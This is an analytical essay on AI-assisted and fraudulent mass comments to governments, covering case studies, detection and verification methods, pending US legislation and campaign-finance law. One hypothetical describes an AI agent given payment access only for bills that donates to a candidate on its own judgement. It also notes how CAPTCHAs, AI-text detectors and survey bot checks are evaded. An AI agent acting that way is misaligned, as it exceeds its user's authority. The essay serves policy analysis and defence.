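Washington State's legislature lets anyone use an online form to register as "pro" or "con" on a bill before a committee hearing. It asks for a name, an address and contact details but apparently doesn't check them, and legislators see the totals. In February 2026, the state had no income tax, and one bill proposed a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. An emergency designation prevented a referendum on the bill, so for many opponents the form was the easiest way left to object.

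They used it in record numbers. The Seattle radio station KVI reported 61,359 against the bill for the Senate hearing and 115,028 against it for the House hearing. The previous record was about 40,000.

Then supporters of the tax began finding their own names on the list of opponents. The Spokesman-Review reported in *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) that somebody had signed in Victoria Hunt, a state senator sponsoring the bill, as an opponent. The list also included Derek Kilmer, a former Democratic congressman, and Adam Glickman, a union official whose opposition went in at 4:32 on a Thursday morning. Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. It also counted about 37,800 duplicates, 15,573 for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing.

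A duplicate is much weaker evidence than a false name. People press a button twice when a page is slow, parents and children share names, and a state of eight million people has many people named Sarah Johnson. John Braun, the Republican leader in the Senate, said both sides had some duplicates.

Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) gives the most detailed check, using 123,289 sign-in records downloaded the evening before the House hearing. It excluded every name that appeared only overnight, on the reasoning that Washington residents are mostly asleep at 2 a.m. This removed about 2,800 opponents and 807 supporters, leaving 90,408 people against the tax and 9,112 for it.

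This is reasonable evidence that fraud didn't create the majority. Treating all 22,251 of the supporters' duplicates as fake opponents and subtracting them from the final House total would also leave more than 90,000. But the overnight test catches only false sign-ins filed overnight. It would have caught Glickman's, but not if it had been filed at noon. The records also can't show whether anyone on the list agreed to be there.

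The post's case against the other side is less convincing. In five hours before dawn on 20 February, 934 people signed in to support the tax, and no name appeared twice. The writer expected about 60 repeats and inferred that somebody had worked from a prepared list. But that estimate came from the daytime records, where many repeats are probably one person signing in twice. A group of 934 different people who each signed in once might have no full names in common. The burst of sign-ins at that hour is still odd.

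Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, describes the Washington campaign as apparently the first of its kind driven by an AI-backed system. The campaign didn't need AI, since a short script or a patient person with a list could mark names as "con". The form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, but Unmitigated Risk notes that commercial services pay people to solve these for $1 to $3 per thousand. At that rate, getting 10,000 false sign-ins past it would cost $10 to $30.

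The forgers' motive is also unclear. They signed in a bill's own sponsor as opposing it, which was almost certain to be discovered. That fits a prank or an attempt to discredit the opposition about as well as an attempt to make the opposition look larger.

April Berg, who chaired the House Finance Committee, said that an initial look had found potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. According to Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), the Chief Clerk's Office was investigating, and the attorney general's office knew about the matter. The initial look was fairly basic. Berg told FOX 13 Seattle, in *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, that staff had searched the list for repeated names after nearly 200 people complained.

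About two weeks later, without waiting for the inquiry, the House passed the tax by 52 votes to 46 after 25 hours of debate, and the Senate agreed by 27 to 21 (Gioino, 2026, *After 93 years and a 25-hour filibuster*). Republicans continued to cite the 100,000 sign-ins after the session ended.

### A go-kart track in Sydney

In all of these cases, somebody was pretending or was accused of it. In a dispute over a Sydney go-kart track, the commenters were real. The track, on one level of a car park, needed the council's permission to stay, and its operators appealed for help on social media. Scully and Henderson (2026), in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, report that supporters, with help from AI, sent 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. The city's previous record for a development application was 800.

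The operator boasted that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. They average about 94 words each, so one person could read them all in three or four working days. The 45-day figure implies about six minutes per submission, which is plausible only if staff also have to log each one, summarise it and decide whether it raises anything new, as consultations often require. Short AI-written letters from real people can therefore take up nearly as much of an official's time as short fraudulent ones.

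The council refused to extend the track's permission because of parking, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*. The operator then asked for a review, seeking to stay until July 2028. The Lord Mayor, Clover Moore, pointed out that elected councillors have to delegate decisions like this one. The 3,682 letters were therefore addressed to unelected decision-makers, who had to decide whether a stadium needed the parking spaces.

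| Case | Sent by software? | Written by AI? | False names? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Mostly | No sign of it; templates with swapped phrases | Nearly 18 million fakes | Repeal went ahead |
| Idaho Medicaid test, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No real commenter behind them | Agency removed the test comments |
| South Coast, 2025 | Through an advocacy platform | Company denies it | Three of the five people who replied | Board rejected the rules |
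| Washington State, 2026 | Suspected | No evidence | More than 100 reported | Legislature passed the tax |
| Sydney go-karts, 2026 | No report of it | Yes, in part | No report of any | Council refused; operator sought a review |

### Eighty-four possible floods

Five cases that made the news are a poor guide to how common this is. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt at a survey. It defines flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that seriously strains a government service. Its definition of an agent is loose enough to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

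The search for such surges covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax and benefits to public consultations, and started with 2,288 candidate services. A case counted only if AI could make submissions easier in a specific way, there was evidence that demand had changed to match, and the government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Of the candidates, 84 cases in 11 countries, under 4%, met all three conditions. Most of the others failed because they lacked that attribution.

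The third test keeps out the researchers' own guesses, but it makes the dataset a record of what officials believe. It misses surges that nobody connected to AI and may include some that officials wrongly attributed to it. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many bodies in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is unlikely for all 84 cases, but the judgements aren't very independent, because by 2025 AI was the obvious thing to blame for any long and oddly fluent letter. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the surges the researchers charted began before ChatGPT existed.

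The dataset has other limits, most of which they state. Language models did the searching and drafting, and one person reviewed the results, checking every case that went in. The search collected only positive cases, so the dataset can suggest where to look for problems, but it can't show what share of services have one or whether Germany is worse off than Japan.

Schmitz and colleagues give a fairly clear picture of how the surges happen. In 87% of the cases, a language model drafted something that reads like a lawyer's letter and a person did the rest by hand. They found no clear signs yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, which they say may be partly because a form with short boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent fills it in. Requests grew more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some of the letters in lawsuits before German social courts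 ran to more than 4,000 pages.

In Japan, a consultation on the national energy plan drew so many submissions that officials blocked some internet addresses and dismissed responses in batches. German authorities have also dismissed comments on environmental assessments in batches. British councils have started using AI to sort opinion in responses to local development plans. Most of the senders in the dataset these examples come from seem to have been ordinary people acting in good faith, though there were a few organised campaigns.

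According to Schmitz and colleagues, the likelihood of a flood of submissions depends on what agents can do, who can afford them, how easily software can navigate the service's website, how much effort a submission used to take, and what the sender stands to gain. The severity depends on how efficiently the office works, whether the law makes it process everything, and how much spare money it has. They put the near-term risk highest for services handling submissions that pay well but used to be difficult to make, such as court claims and tax returns.

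Consultations fit this scheme awkwardly. Most have always been easy to enter, and a comment pays its sender nothing, so a machinist has less reason to write to the Labor Department than to claim a tax refund. Both facts suggest a lower risk. But the scheme is based on the value of a submission to the person who makes it, and a gas company or a union may care about the combined effect of all the comments. A business that expects to lose millions under a rule could find 20,000 emails well worth paying for. The severity factors also apply to American rulemaking, because an agency has to look through every comment to find the significant ones.

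Automated comments have so far put moderate strain on public consultations. Schmitz and colleagues think the strain is no worse than that caused by earlier mass comment campaigns. They think governments will mostly cope, because fees and limits on access have worked before. Those remedies also keep out people such as a cleaner who reads English slowly.

### Whether numbers move officials

If officials ignore numbers, a flood wastes their time and does little else. The answer seems to depend on which officials they are.

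Regulatory agencies mostly resist mass comment campaigns. Steven Balla and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), studied more than 1,000 such campaigns on rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency was generally less responsive to the campaigns than to other comments. The law would lead one to expect this, but the study can't rule out other reasons. Organisations run mass campaigns on the most contested rules, on which an agency has often already made up its mind. They also tend to ask for sweeping changes, whereas a chemical company's engineer might ask for a different number in one paragraph.

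Elected politicians are easier to sway, at least when real constituents contact them. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They chose at random which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents, and those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That is a large effect for a few phone calls, on a subject where most legislators probably had no strong commitment beforehand.

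Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians treat machine-written emails differently. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators on subjects including guns, schools and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model released that year, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner report in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that the response rate was less than two percentage points higher for the student-written emails, and that on some subjects there was almost no difference.

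A reply is weak evidence of influence. Offices answer letters from people they have no intention of agreeing with, often with a standard text, so the experiment shows that the emails got past staff, not that they changed anybody's vote. It also used single emails, each of which might have come from one worried voter, whereas a legislator who gets 20,000 in a week knows that somebody has organised them. However, GPT-3 is now badly out of date, and there is no reason to think that staff would do better against current models.

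The recent cases are rougher evidence, and they point in different directions. On the South Coast, board members used to a handful of comments got 20,000 and voted in line with the emails. In Washington, legislators got far more comments and went against them, on a bill that had already passed the Senate on party lines. The number of comments probably matters most where officials are undecided, the subject is obscure and comments are normally rare. A local air board fits that description much better than a state legislature in a famous fight over tax. Small public bodies are also the least likely to have a security team that can investigate 20,000 emails.

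Repeated floods of automated comments may also lead officials to discount everything they receive. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asked in Planning Magazine, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" In Washington, Berg told whoever had manipulated the sign-ins that they had called every sign-in into question. According to the best available analysis, most of the names belonged to people who had filled in the form once, during the day, because they opposed the tax.

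## Can officials tell who is behind a submission?

Washington State's sign-in totals lost much of their value because nobody had checked who was signing in. Rules about AI agents will have the same problem if officials can't tell an agent's message from a person's. Officials can't exclude agents, or give them a hearing of their own, without knowing which submissions are theirs. If officials accept agents as delegates, they need to separate the opinions that users confirmed from those that agents inferred. The corporate analogy relies on sponsors identifying themselves.

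Only on the purest version of the tool view, where an agency weighs reasons and ignores numbers, does it not need to know who is behind a submission. Even then, it has to find out whether the rescue crew exists.

Automated, AI-written and falsely attributed comments need different checks, and so do repeat filings by one person. Most methods catch only one of these.

### Examining the text

Agencies have long used software to find copied comments. One common technique breaks each comment into short runs of words, then divides the number of runs that two comments share by the total number of distinct runs in the pair. If two comments have 100 distinct runs each and share 90, the pair has 110 distinct runs and a similarity of 90/110, or 0.82. Software can then group comments whose similarity is above some threshold so that staff can read them together.

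Software that groups near-identical comments works well on form letters. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in November 2024 that one agency had used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. The software excludes nobody and still allows anonymous comments. The main danger is that when a cleaner adds a sentence about her own hours to her union's letter, the software groups it with the unedited copies and staff treat them all as identical.

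Text matching fails when an AI model rewrites the letter for each sender, because the versions may share almost no phrases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service faces this problem. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (July 2026) shows that most proposed tax rules draw few comments. Of ten proposals that GAO picked at random, seven had drawn 25 or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital asset transactions has 44,821 comments, and one on a clean hydrogen tax credit has 29,989.

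Interest groups gave their members templates for comments on the hydrogen rule. On the digital asset rule, some commenters said they had used AI, and officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear.

The IRS has matching software that it bought for lawsuits, and GAO found that it helped with the digital asset comments. But staff have used it on only about five proposals, partly because uploading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting them by hand. The IRS told GAO in January 2026 that it had no way to identify comments written with AI. It has no policy on such comments or on mass campaigns, and its handbook on regulations discusses neither.

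GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, refused, saying that its guidelines reflect long experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. Some evidence supports Treasury's position, since officials said that neither docket had substantially changed the timetable and that they had enough staff. GAO documents a risk more than a failure, and its evidence of AI use on the digital asset docket comes from commenters who admitted it. But the risk is growing. Marcum and Paine calculate that published comments on federal rules averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, mostly because a few dockets drew very large numbers of comments.

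A language model could group comments by the points they make, even when the wording varies. IRS lawyers told GAO they would first have to decide whether this satisfies the Administrative Procedure Act. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking and cites a warning that agencies could engage with comments only superficially if AI reads them and drafts the replies. That risk is a good reason to have staff read at least one comment from each group the software forms and every comment it can't place, but a weaker reason to avoid the software, because an official with 44,821 comments and no help will probably skim.

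Officials can also look for signs that a model wrote the text, often by measuring how predictable the wording is. Early detectors were unfair to non-native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as AI-written. Newer detectors do much better on long passages, but many comments are short, and anyone can edit a draft or ask a model for plainer wording to avoid detection.

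Small error rates also add up on a large docket. Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 comments, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 1,800 AI-written comments and 160 human ones, so about one in twelve flagged comments was written by a person. Some of the 160 people wrongly flagged will have described their own lives in careful, formal English.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether an AI chose the words. It would flag the cleaner's comment, although she corrected it and agrees with it, and it would pass a letter that a lobbyist typed by hand and signed with a stranger's name.

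### Checking the sender

An agency can email each commenter a link and accept the comment only after somebody clicks it. This protects people whose real addresses a forger has used. If Washington's legislature had done this, Adam Glickman would have received a message asking whether he opposed a tax he supports. But a forger who registers a web domain can create as many addresses as he likes and click every link automatically. The machinist's agent could also click the link if he has given it access to his email. People without email would need another way to comment, and an anonymous commenter would need at least a disposable address.

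According to Revesz, Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA v2 to help ensure that commenters were human. The service asks some visitors to pick out pictures of things like traffic lights. In September 2024, two months before Revesz wrote, researchers at ETH Zurich described a program that solved every reCAPTCHA v2 puzzle it attempted. Schmitz and colleagues also conclude that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify human visitors. The tests still stop crude scripts, but they are harder for blind people, who have to use an audio version, and for anyone who struggles with small pictures.

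Checking identity documents is a much stronger safeguard. If each commenter logged in with a verified account, an agency could reject invented people and notice repeat filings. Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea already have mandatory digital identity systems. The United States has no national equivalent, and millions of American adults have no current photo ID. Foreigners can also comment on American rules, so a check designed for residents could shut out a Canadian manufacturer with a good objection to a safety standard.

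The larger harm is to anonymity. Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, and the cleaner has reason to submit one, since she is accusing her employer of rounding down her hours. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had handed out flyers against a school tax. But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that Washington State could generally publish the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. An agency could collect names without publishing them, but the cleaner would have to trust it to keep hers secret.

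South Korea's experience suggests caution about identity checks. From 2007 the country made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from a company that ran two of the country's most popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year, finding little sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

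Identity checks also don't show that the named person wrote or read a comment. If the machinist lets his agent use his login, the agent's comment appears under his verified name.

### Proving that someone is one person

A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, sets two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential, and websites must not be able to trace a holder's activity from one site to another, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

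Suppose the cleaner visits a post office, shows that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, and leaves with a secret number, *k*, on her phone. The issuer keeps a list of coded entries, one for each holder. When she comments on a docket whose public number is *d*, her phone computes a tag:

*t* = H(*k*, *d*)

H always gives the same result for the same inputs, but it is a one-way function, so nobody can feasibly work backwards from *t* to *k*. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the agency that the tag comes from a secret matching some entry on the list without revealing which one. If she comments on the same docket again, her phone produces the same tag, so the website can replace her first comment instead of counting both. On another docket, *d* is different, so the tag is too, and nobody can link the comments by their tags.

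This is probably the best technical answer for an official who wants an honest count, because it limits repetition and still lets people comment anonymously. But a person can lend or sell a credential. If people would rent theirs for $20, a campaign could buy 20,000 genuine-looking comments for $400,000. The same number would have cost $10,000 at the fifty cents a comment that broadband companies paid in 2017, but an industry that expects to lose millions under a rule could still afford the higher price. The limit of one per person also fails if people can get credentials from several issuers that can't spot the overlap.

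Enrolling people for credentials is also a problem. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, gives credentials to people who let a device scan their irises. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country in March 2024. Enrolling at a post office would worry people less, but those who avoid government offices would still have no credential.

A credential also doesn't prove that its holder personally sent the submission. An agency that received the machinist's comment would know that he was one real person who hadn't commented before, but not that he had never seen the comment.

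### Disclosure, fees and limits

Some governments require people who use bots to say so. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". It counts a site as an online platform only if it has at least ten million American visitors a month.

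The gas heater campaign in Southern California would fall outside this law even if bots had sent every email, because an air district's vote on a rule isn't an election and its inbox isn't a popular website. A legislature could write a broader law, which would probably get honest companies to label their agents but would do little about forgers, who are already breaking the law. Labels don't have to reveal the user's name, so users could stay anonymous.

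Fees don't depend on anyone's honesty. At $1 a comment, the college student who filed 7.7 million fake comments on net neutrality would have owed $7.7 million, which would surely have stopped him. Whoever paid for the 20,000 gas heater emails would have owed only $20,000. A fee therefore works best against pranksters and worst against companies with money at stake, and it would discourage the cleaner more than either. If she paid by card, her name would also be attached to the comment.

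A limit on comments per sender works only if the agency can tell senders apart. A limit by name would count everyone in Washington called Sarah Johnson as one sender, and a limit by internet address would let one person at a public library use up the allowance for everyone there. A personhood credential would make the limit work much better. An agency worried about reading time would also need a word limit, with an exception for technical evidence, because limiting the number of comments wouldn't make each one shorter.

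| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Who may lose out | Anonymous comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | Copied letters | The same argument in new words | People who add a sentence to a form letter | Unaffected |
| Detecting AI writing | Unedited AI text | Edited text, human forgeries | Honest writers it flags by mistake | Unaffected |
| Confirming by email | Misuse of a real address | Addresses the forger controls | People without email | Possible with a disposable address |
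| CAPTCHA | Crude scripts | Current AI, paid solvers | Some disabled people | Unaffected |
| Identity check | Invented people, repeat filings | Borrowed logins | People without documents, foreigners | Agency could learn the name |
| Personhood credential | Invented people, repeat filings | Rented or lent credentials | People who can't or won't enrol | Preserved if the system works |
| Disclosure rule | Agents with honest operators | Anyone who lies | People whose labelled comments get less attention | Preserved |
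| Fee | Cheap bulk filing | Well-funded campaigns | Poorer people | Payment may reveal the name |
| Limit per sender | Repeat filing, if senders are identifiable | Filings under many identities | People who share a name or connection | Depends on how the agency identifies senders |

Most dockets receive few comments, so an agency could leave its form open to everyone and add the stricter checks only when comments arrive by the thousand. That would spare most commenters the trouble, but a forger could avoid the checks by staying below the threshold.

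### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has been considering a narrower answer in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9643. When an electronic comment arrives, the bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted it. Agencies would also have to decide, where practicable, whether a comment belonged to a mass campaign, and label it if so. The White House budget office would have 240 days to advise them on how to do this.

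The verification clause applies to whoever sends a comment, not whoever wrote it. If the cleaner has a chatbot write her comment and submits it herself, she passes. So do a temporary worker who spends a week submitting AI-written comments for a trucking company and a forger who types in names from a phone book. The machinist's comment fails, although he is a real person with real savings who told his agent to speak up. The check therefore blocks software acting for a genuine principal but misses people who deceive the agency by hand.

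The bill also doesn't specify what an agency should do with a comment that fails the check. It requires a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments, but whether a comment is computer-generated depends on who or what wrote it, which the agency wouldn't have checked. Agencies would have a year to write these policies, while GAO would have two years to report on how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are. Congress would therefore be asking for rules about such comments before it had advice on how to recognise them.

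The definition of a mass comment is better than the wording test most software uses, because it includes comments that are "substantively identical". It would cover 500 rewritten versions of one complaint about night flights, if the agency could find them. But it applies only to comments from different signatories, so it would not cover the same 500 comments if an organiser filed them all under her own name, even though the staff would have just as much to read.

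The bill describes mass comments as a vital part of the process, and one clause provides that nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider them. Readers would therefore learn that 10,000 letters came from one campaign, but the letters' weight would not change. No such clause protects computer-generated comments, so an agency could try to discount them. However, IRS officials told GAO that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI wrote them.

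As introduced, the bill would also have let agencies post one representative copy of a mass comment, marked with the number of matching submissions. The Environmental Protection Agency already does something similar. Marcum and Haddad found that the agency had received 121,798 comments on its proposed rule on federally protected waters and posted 2,095, of which 47 each stood for a mass campaign. The House considered an earlier version of the bill in 2024. In a speech included in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a supporter said that members of Congress also get the same paragraph thousands of times, and that the posted number would show how many copies had come in.

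The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a substitute that drops this provision but keeps the human check and the labels (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643*, 2026). The committee approved an amended bill, presumably Comer's version, on 22 July. Higgins said the sponsors had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill" (House Oversight Committee, *Markup Wrap Up*, 2026). According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, all 24 votes in favour came from Republicans and all 19 against came from Democrats. The bill had gone no further by August.

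Some of the bill's ideas repeat advice agencies already have. GAO notes that the Administrative Conference suggested in 2021 that agencies post a single example of identical comments, or report how many there were. The Conference also wanted agencies to let people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names, even after the deadline. Neither version of the bill mentions falsely attributed comments. Under Revesz, the White House regulatory office set up an informal group of officials from many agencies to share tips about them. The Conference is now revisiting the subject. It advertised for consultants in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and asked the public in October how agencies should process comments.

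### Fewer messages or more capacity

Verification is only one way to deal with a flood of submissions. Schmitz and colleagues have a dataset of 84 possible floods across many kinds of government service, and they sort responses into those that suppress demand and those that increase the capacity to handle it.

| Approach | Examples | Main drawback | In a public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, appointments in person, limits on access | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people | Charge for comments or require a login |
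| Reduce the expected benefit | Smaller payments, fines for failed claims | Usually needs legislation | Stop treating totals as evidence of opinion |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, built-in identity checks | Expensive, and can take years | Ask specific questions instead of offering an empty box |
| Use AI in processing | Sorting, drafting replies, routine decisions | Legal limits, dependence on suppliers | Group comments by argument |

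Governments responded in 56% of the cases. They made submitting harder in 14 cases, made small design changes in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after what officials described as a wave of AI-generated requests.

Schmitz and colleagues warn that the quickest of these measures are also the least fair. An office can impose a fee during a surge, but a redesign may take years, so unprepared governments will resort to fees. They recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, build digital identity into them and settle which responses are legal. The advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on theory and on earlier surges. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the responses worked, and they leave the effectiveness of digital identity to future research.

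Their second approach, reducing the benefit, looks more promising for consultations than for welfare, where it means paying people less. A campaign that sends 20,000 emails hopes officials will treat the number as a measure of public opinion. If officials got their evidence of public opinion elsewhere, the campaign would have much less to gain, and the cleaner could still send her comment for free.

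### Asking a sample of the public

Officials who want to know how many people support a proposal could poll a random sample. For *n* respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is at most about 0.98/√*n*, or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. Nobody can improve their side's result by sending more messages, because officials choose the respondents.

With the overnight names removed, about 91% of sign-ins on Washington's form opposed the income tax. Even if all the remaining names were genuine, that figure describes only people who heard about the form and cared enough to use it. A survey of 1,000 people would have given a much better idea of what the state's residents thought, without a public form that forgers could fill in.

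Surveys are also vulnerable to AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. An agency would do better to sample from a list of addresses and contact people by post, by phone or in person. Many people still won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An American agency would also normally need clearance from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions, and getting it can take months.

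A survey is also a poor way to be heard. If a rescue crew of twelve lives in a state of eight million people, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in 670 chance of including any of them. Most of the people sampled will never have thought about the boat ramp. A panel that studies the evidence first, as South Korea's did on the Shin-Kori reactors, gives more considered answers, but it costs much more and somebody would still need to tell it about the floods.

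So an agency could survey a sample of the public instead of counting comments, but it would still need to invite comments. A good survey might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is too much for a rule that draws eleven comments but reasonable for the few rules that draw tens of thousands. An agency might also look for people with relevant experience instead of waiting for them to write. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Conference of the United States* lists an essay arguing that other kinds of outreach can bring in useful feedback and take pressure off notice and comment. If the park agency had phoned the county's rescue crews, it would have learned about winter launches before it proposed closing the ramp.

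## Money and messages that no person ordered

An agency that traces a comment to the machinist still has to decide whether the comment was his act. Public comment law gives little guidance on this question. Campaign finance law gives a great deal, because donors who reach a legal limit have an obvious reason to disguise their next gift as someone else's.

### Who may give to a federal candidate

For the 2026 elections, one person could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and the general election. The Federal Election Commission enforces the limit, and its *Who can and can't contribute* lists the sources a campaign must refuse, which include corporations, labour unions, federal contractors, foreign nationals and anyone giving in another person's name.

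The corporate ban applies to small businesses too, so the owner of an incorporated grocery shop must give from a personal account, not the shop's. Under the ban on giving in another's name, a donor who has reached the limit cannot give a friend money to pass on, and a company cannot use bonuses to repay employees for their gifts. The foreign ban is the broadest. It covers money that foreign nationals give or direct, and it applies to state and local elections.

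A limited liability company, or LLC, is a simple form of business whose owners are called members. The FEC treats an LLC as a corporation, which can't give to candidates, if the LLC files its taxes as one or has publicly traded shares. Otherwise the FEC treats it as a partnership, and a share of any gift it makes counts toward each partner's own limit. If two sisters own an LLC equally and it gives $3,500, $1,750 counts toward each sister's limit. If an LLC has one human member and doesn't file as a corporation, the whole gift counts as that member's.

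Super PACs, committees that spend on elections but give nothing to candidates, may take unlimited money from companies, a rule that follows from *Citizens United*. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending doesn't corrupt candidates, gifts to a group that only spends independently can't corrupt them either. The donors in that case were individuals, but the FEC extended the reasoning to companies and unions a few months later. Federal contractors and foreign nationals still can't give to super PACs.

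### The test for minors

In 2002 Congress banned political donations by anyone under 18 because it suspected parents of giving through their children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban the next year, finding little evidence that parents did this. The FEC instead allows a minor to donate if the decision is knowing and voluntary, the money is the minor's own, and nobody else supplied it for that purpose or controls the donation.

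This is probably the closest thing American election law has to a test of whether a person's political will is their own. It doesn't apply to adults, so a man who gives to a candidate only because his wife kept urging him to has still made a valid contribution.

Strictly speaking, an agent can't take the test, because the rule is for individuals. But any proposal to let agents donate in their own right would need a similar test, so how an agent would do on this one still matters.

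**Knowing and voluntary.** Today's agents would do well on the knowledge requirement. They can explain the contribution limit, the candidate's voting record and the difference between a campaign and a super PAC, which is more than the FEC expects of a sixteen-year-old. It is much harder to say whether an agent's decision is voluntary. Nobody is threatening the agent, but a developer trained the dispositions that produced its choice, and a model trained to be helpful may take a user's passing remark about a candidate as a request. A child can notice parental pressure and sometimes resist it, but an agent may not be able to do the same with its training.

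**Own money.** A minor can donate wages, money from a trust that benefits them, or money from a bank account in their own name. The rule covers money the minor "owned or controlled". The machinist's agent controls his payment account in a sense, but so does a child holding a parent's credit card, and the FEC can't have meant to let that child donate with it. An agent that earned fees and kept them in a digital wallet would have a better argument, though the fees would probably still legally belong to whoever ran the agent.

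The agent clearly fails the requirement that the gift not be "in any way controlled by another individual", because the machinist can cancel the payment, change the instructions or delete the agent. If a company ran the agent, a literal reader could object that a company is not an individual. That wouldn't help the company much, because its own gift to a candidate would be illegal.

An agent could pass only if nobody could stop it or change its aims. Developers and regulators want roughly the opposite, so a well-designed agent should fail.

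### One gift, made four ways

Suppose the machinist's agent has a payment account, and $3,500 goes to Ruiz, a candidate for the House, for the general election.

If he told the agent to send it, the gift is his, just as if he had used his bank's website. It is lawful if he is a citizen or permanent resident, isn't a federal contractor, uses his own money and hasn't already given Ruiz anything for that election. But if he owns an incorporated repair business and the agent pays from its account by mistake, Ruiz has received an illegal corporate contribution.

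Now suppose he told the agent to spend up to $5,000 a year on candidates who will protect pensions, and it picked Ruiz. He set the budget and the purpose, so the gift is probably still his. But the agent chose the candidate, which is most of the decision. Under federal rules, if a go-between has any control over which candidate gets a donor's money, the gift counts against the go-between's limit as well as the donor's. Corporations generally can't be go-betweens.

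If the company that built the model had steered it towards certain candidates, the FEC would have to decide whether this made the company a go-between, even though it never handled the money. If the company were foreign, the ban on foreign nationals directing political donations might also apply. A model that leans towards one party by accident is a harder case, because nobody directed its choices.

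The machinist may have forgotten to mention a $2,000 cheque he posted to Ruiz in August. His gifts would then total $5,500, and the campaign would have to resolve the extra $2,000, normally within 60 days.

In the third version, the machinist gave the agent access to his account only so that it could pay his bills. It reads his complaints about pension fees, concludes that Ruiz deserves support and sends her campaign money. The FEC publishes the names of people who give a campaign more than $200, so the public record will list him as a supporter, though he never decided to give. The ban on one person giving in another's name fits badly because the agent is not a person. The most natural reading is that nobody has made a contribution. On that reading, Ruiz is holding money that software sent by mistake, and she should return it once she knows. If the machinist finds out and lets the gift stand,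 ordinary agency law would probably treat him as having approved it, but the answer is unsettled if he never looks at his statement.

In the last version, the agent runs an LLC that he set up to sell reconditioned lathes, and the agent pays Ruiz from the company's account. If he is the only member and the LLC doesn't file taxes as a corporation, the FEC would normally count the gift as his. If it does, the gift is illegal, but the LLC could lawfully send the same $3,500, or even $350,000, to a super PAC that supports Ruiz. As in the bill-paying case, it is unclear whether a gift that no human approved is really the company's.

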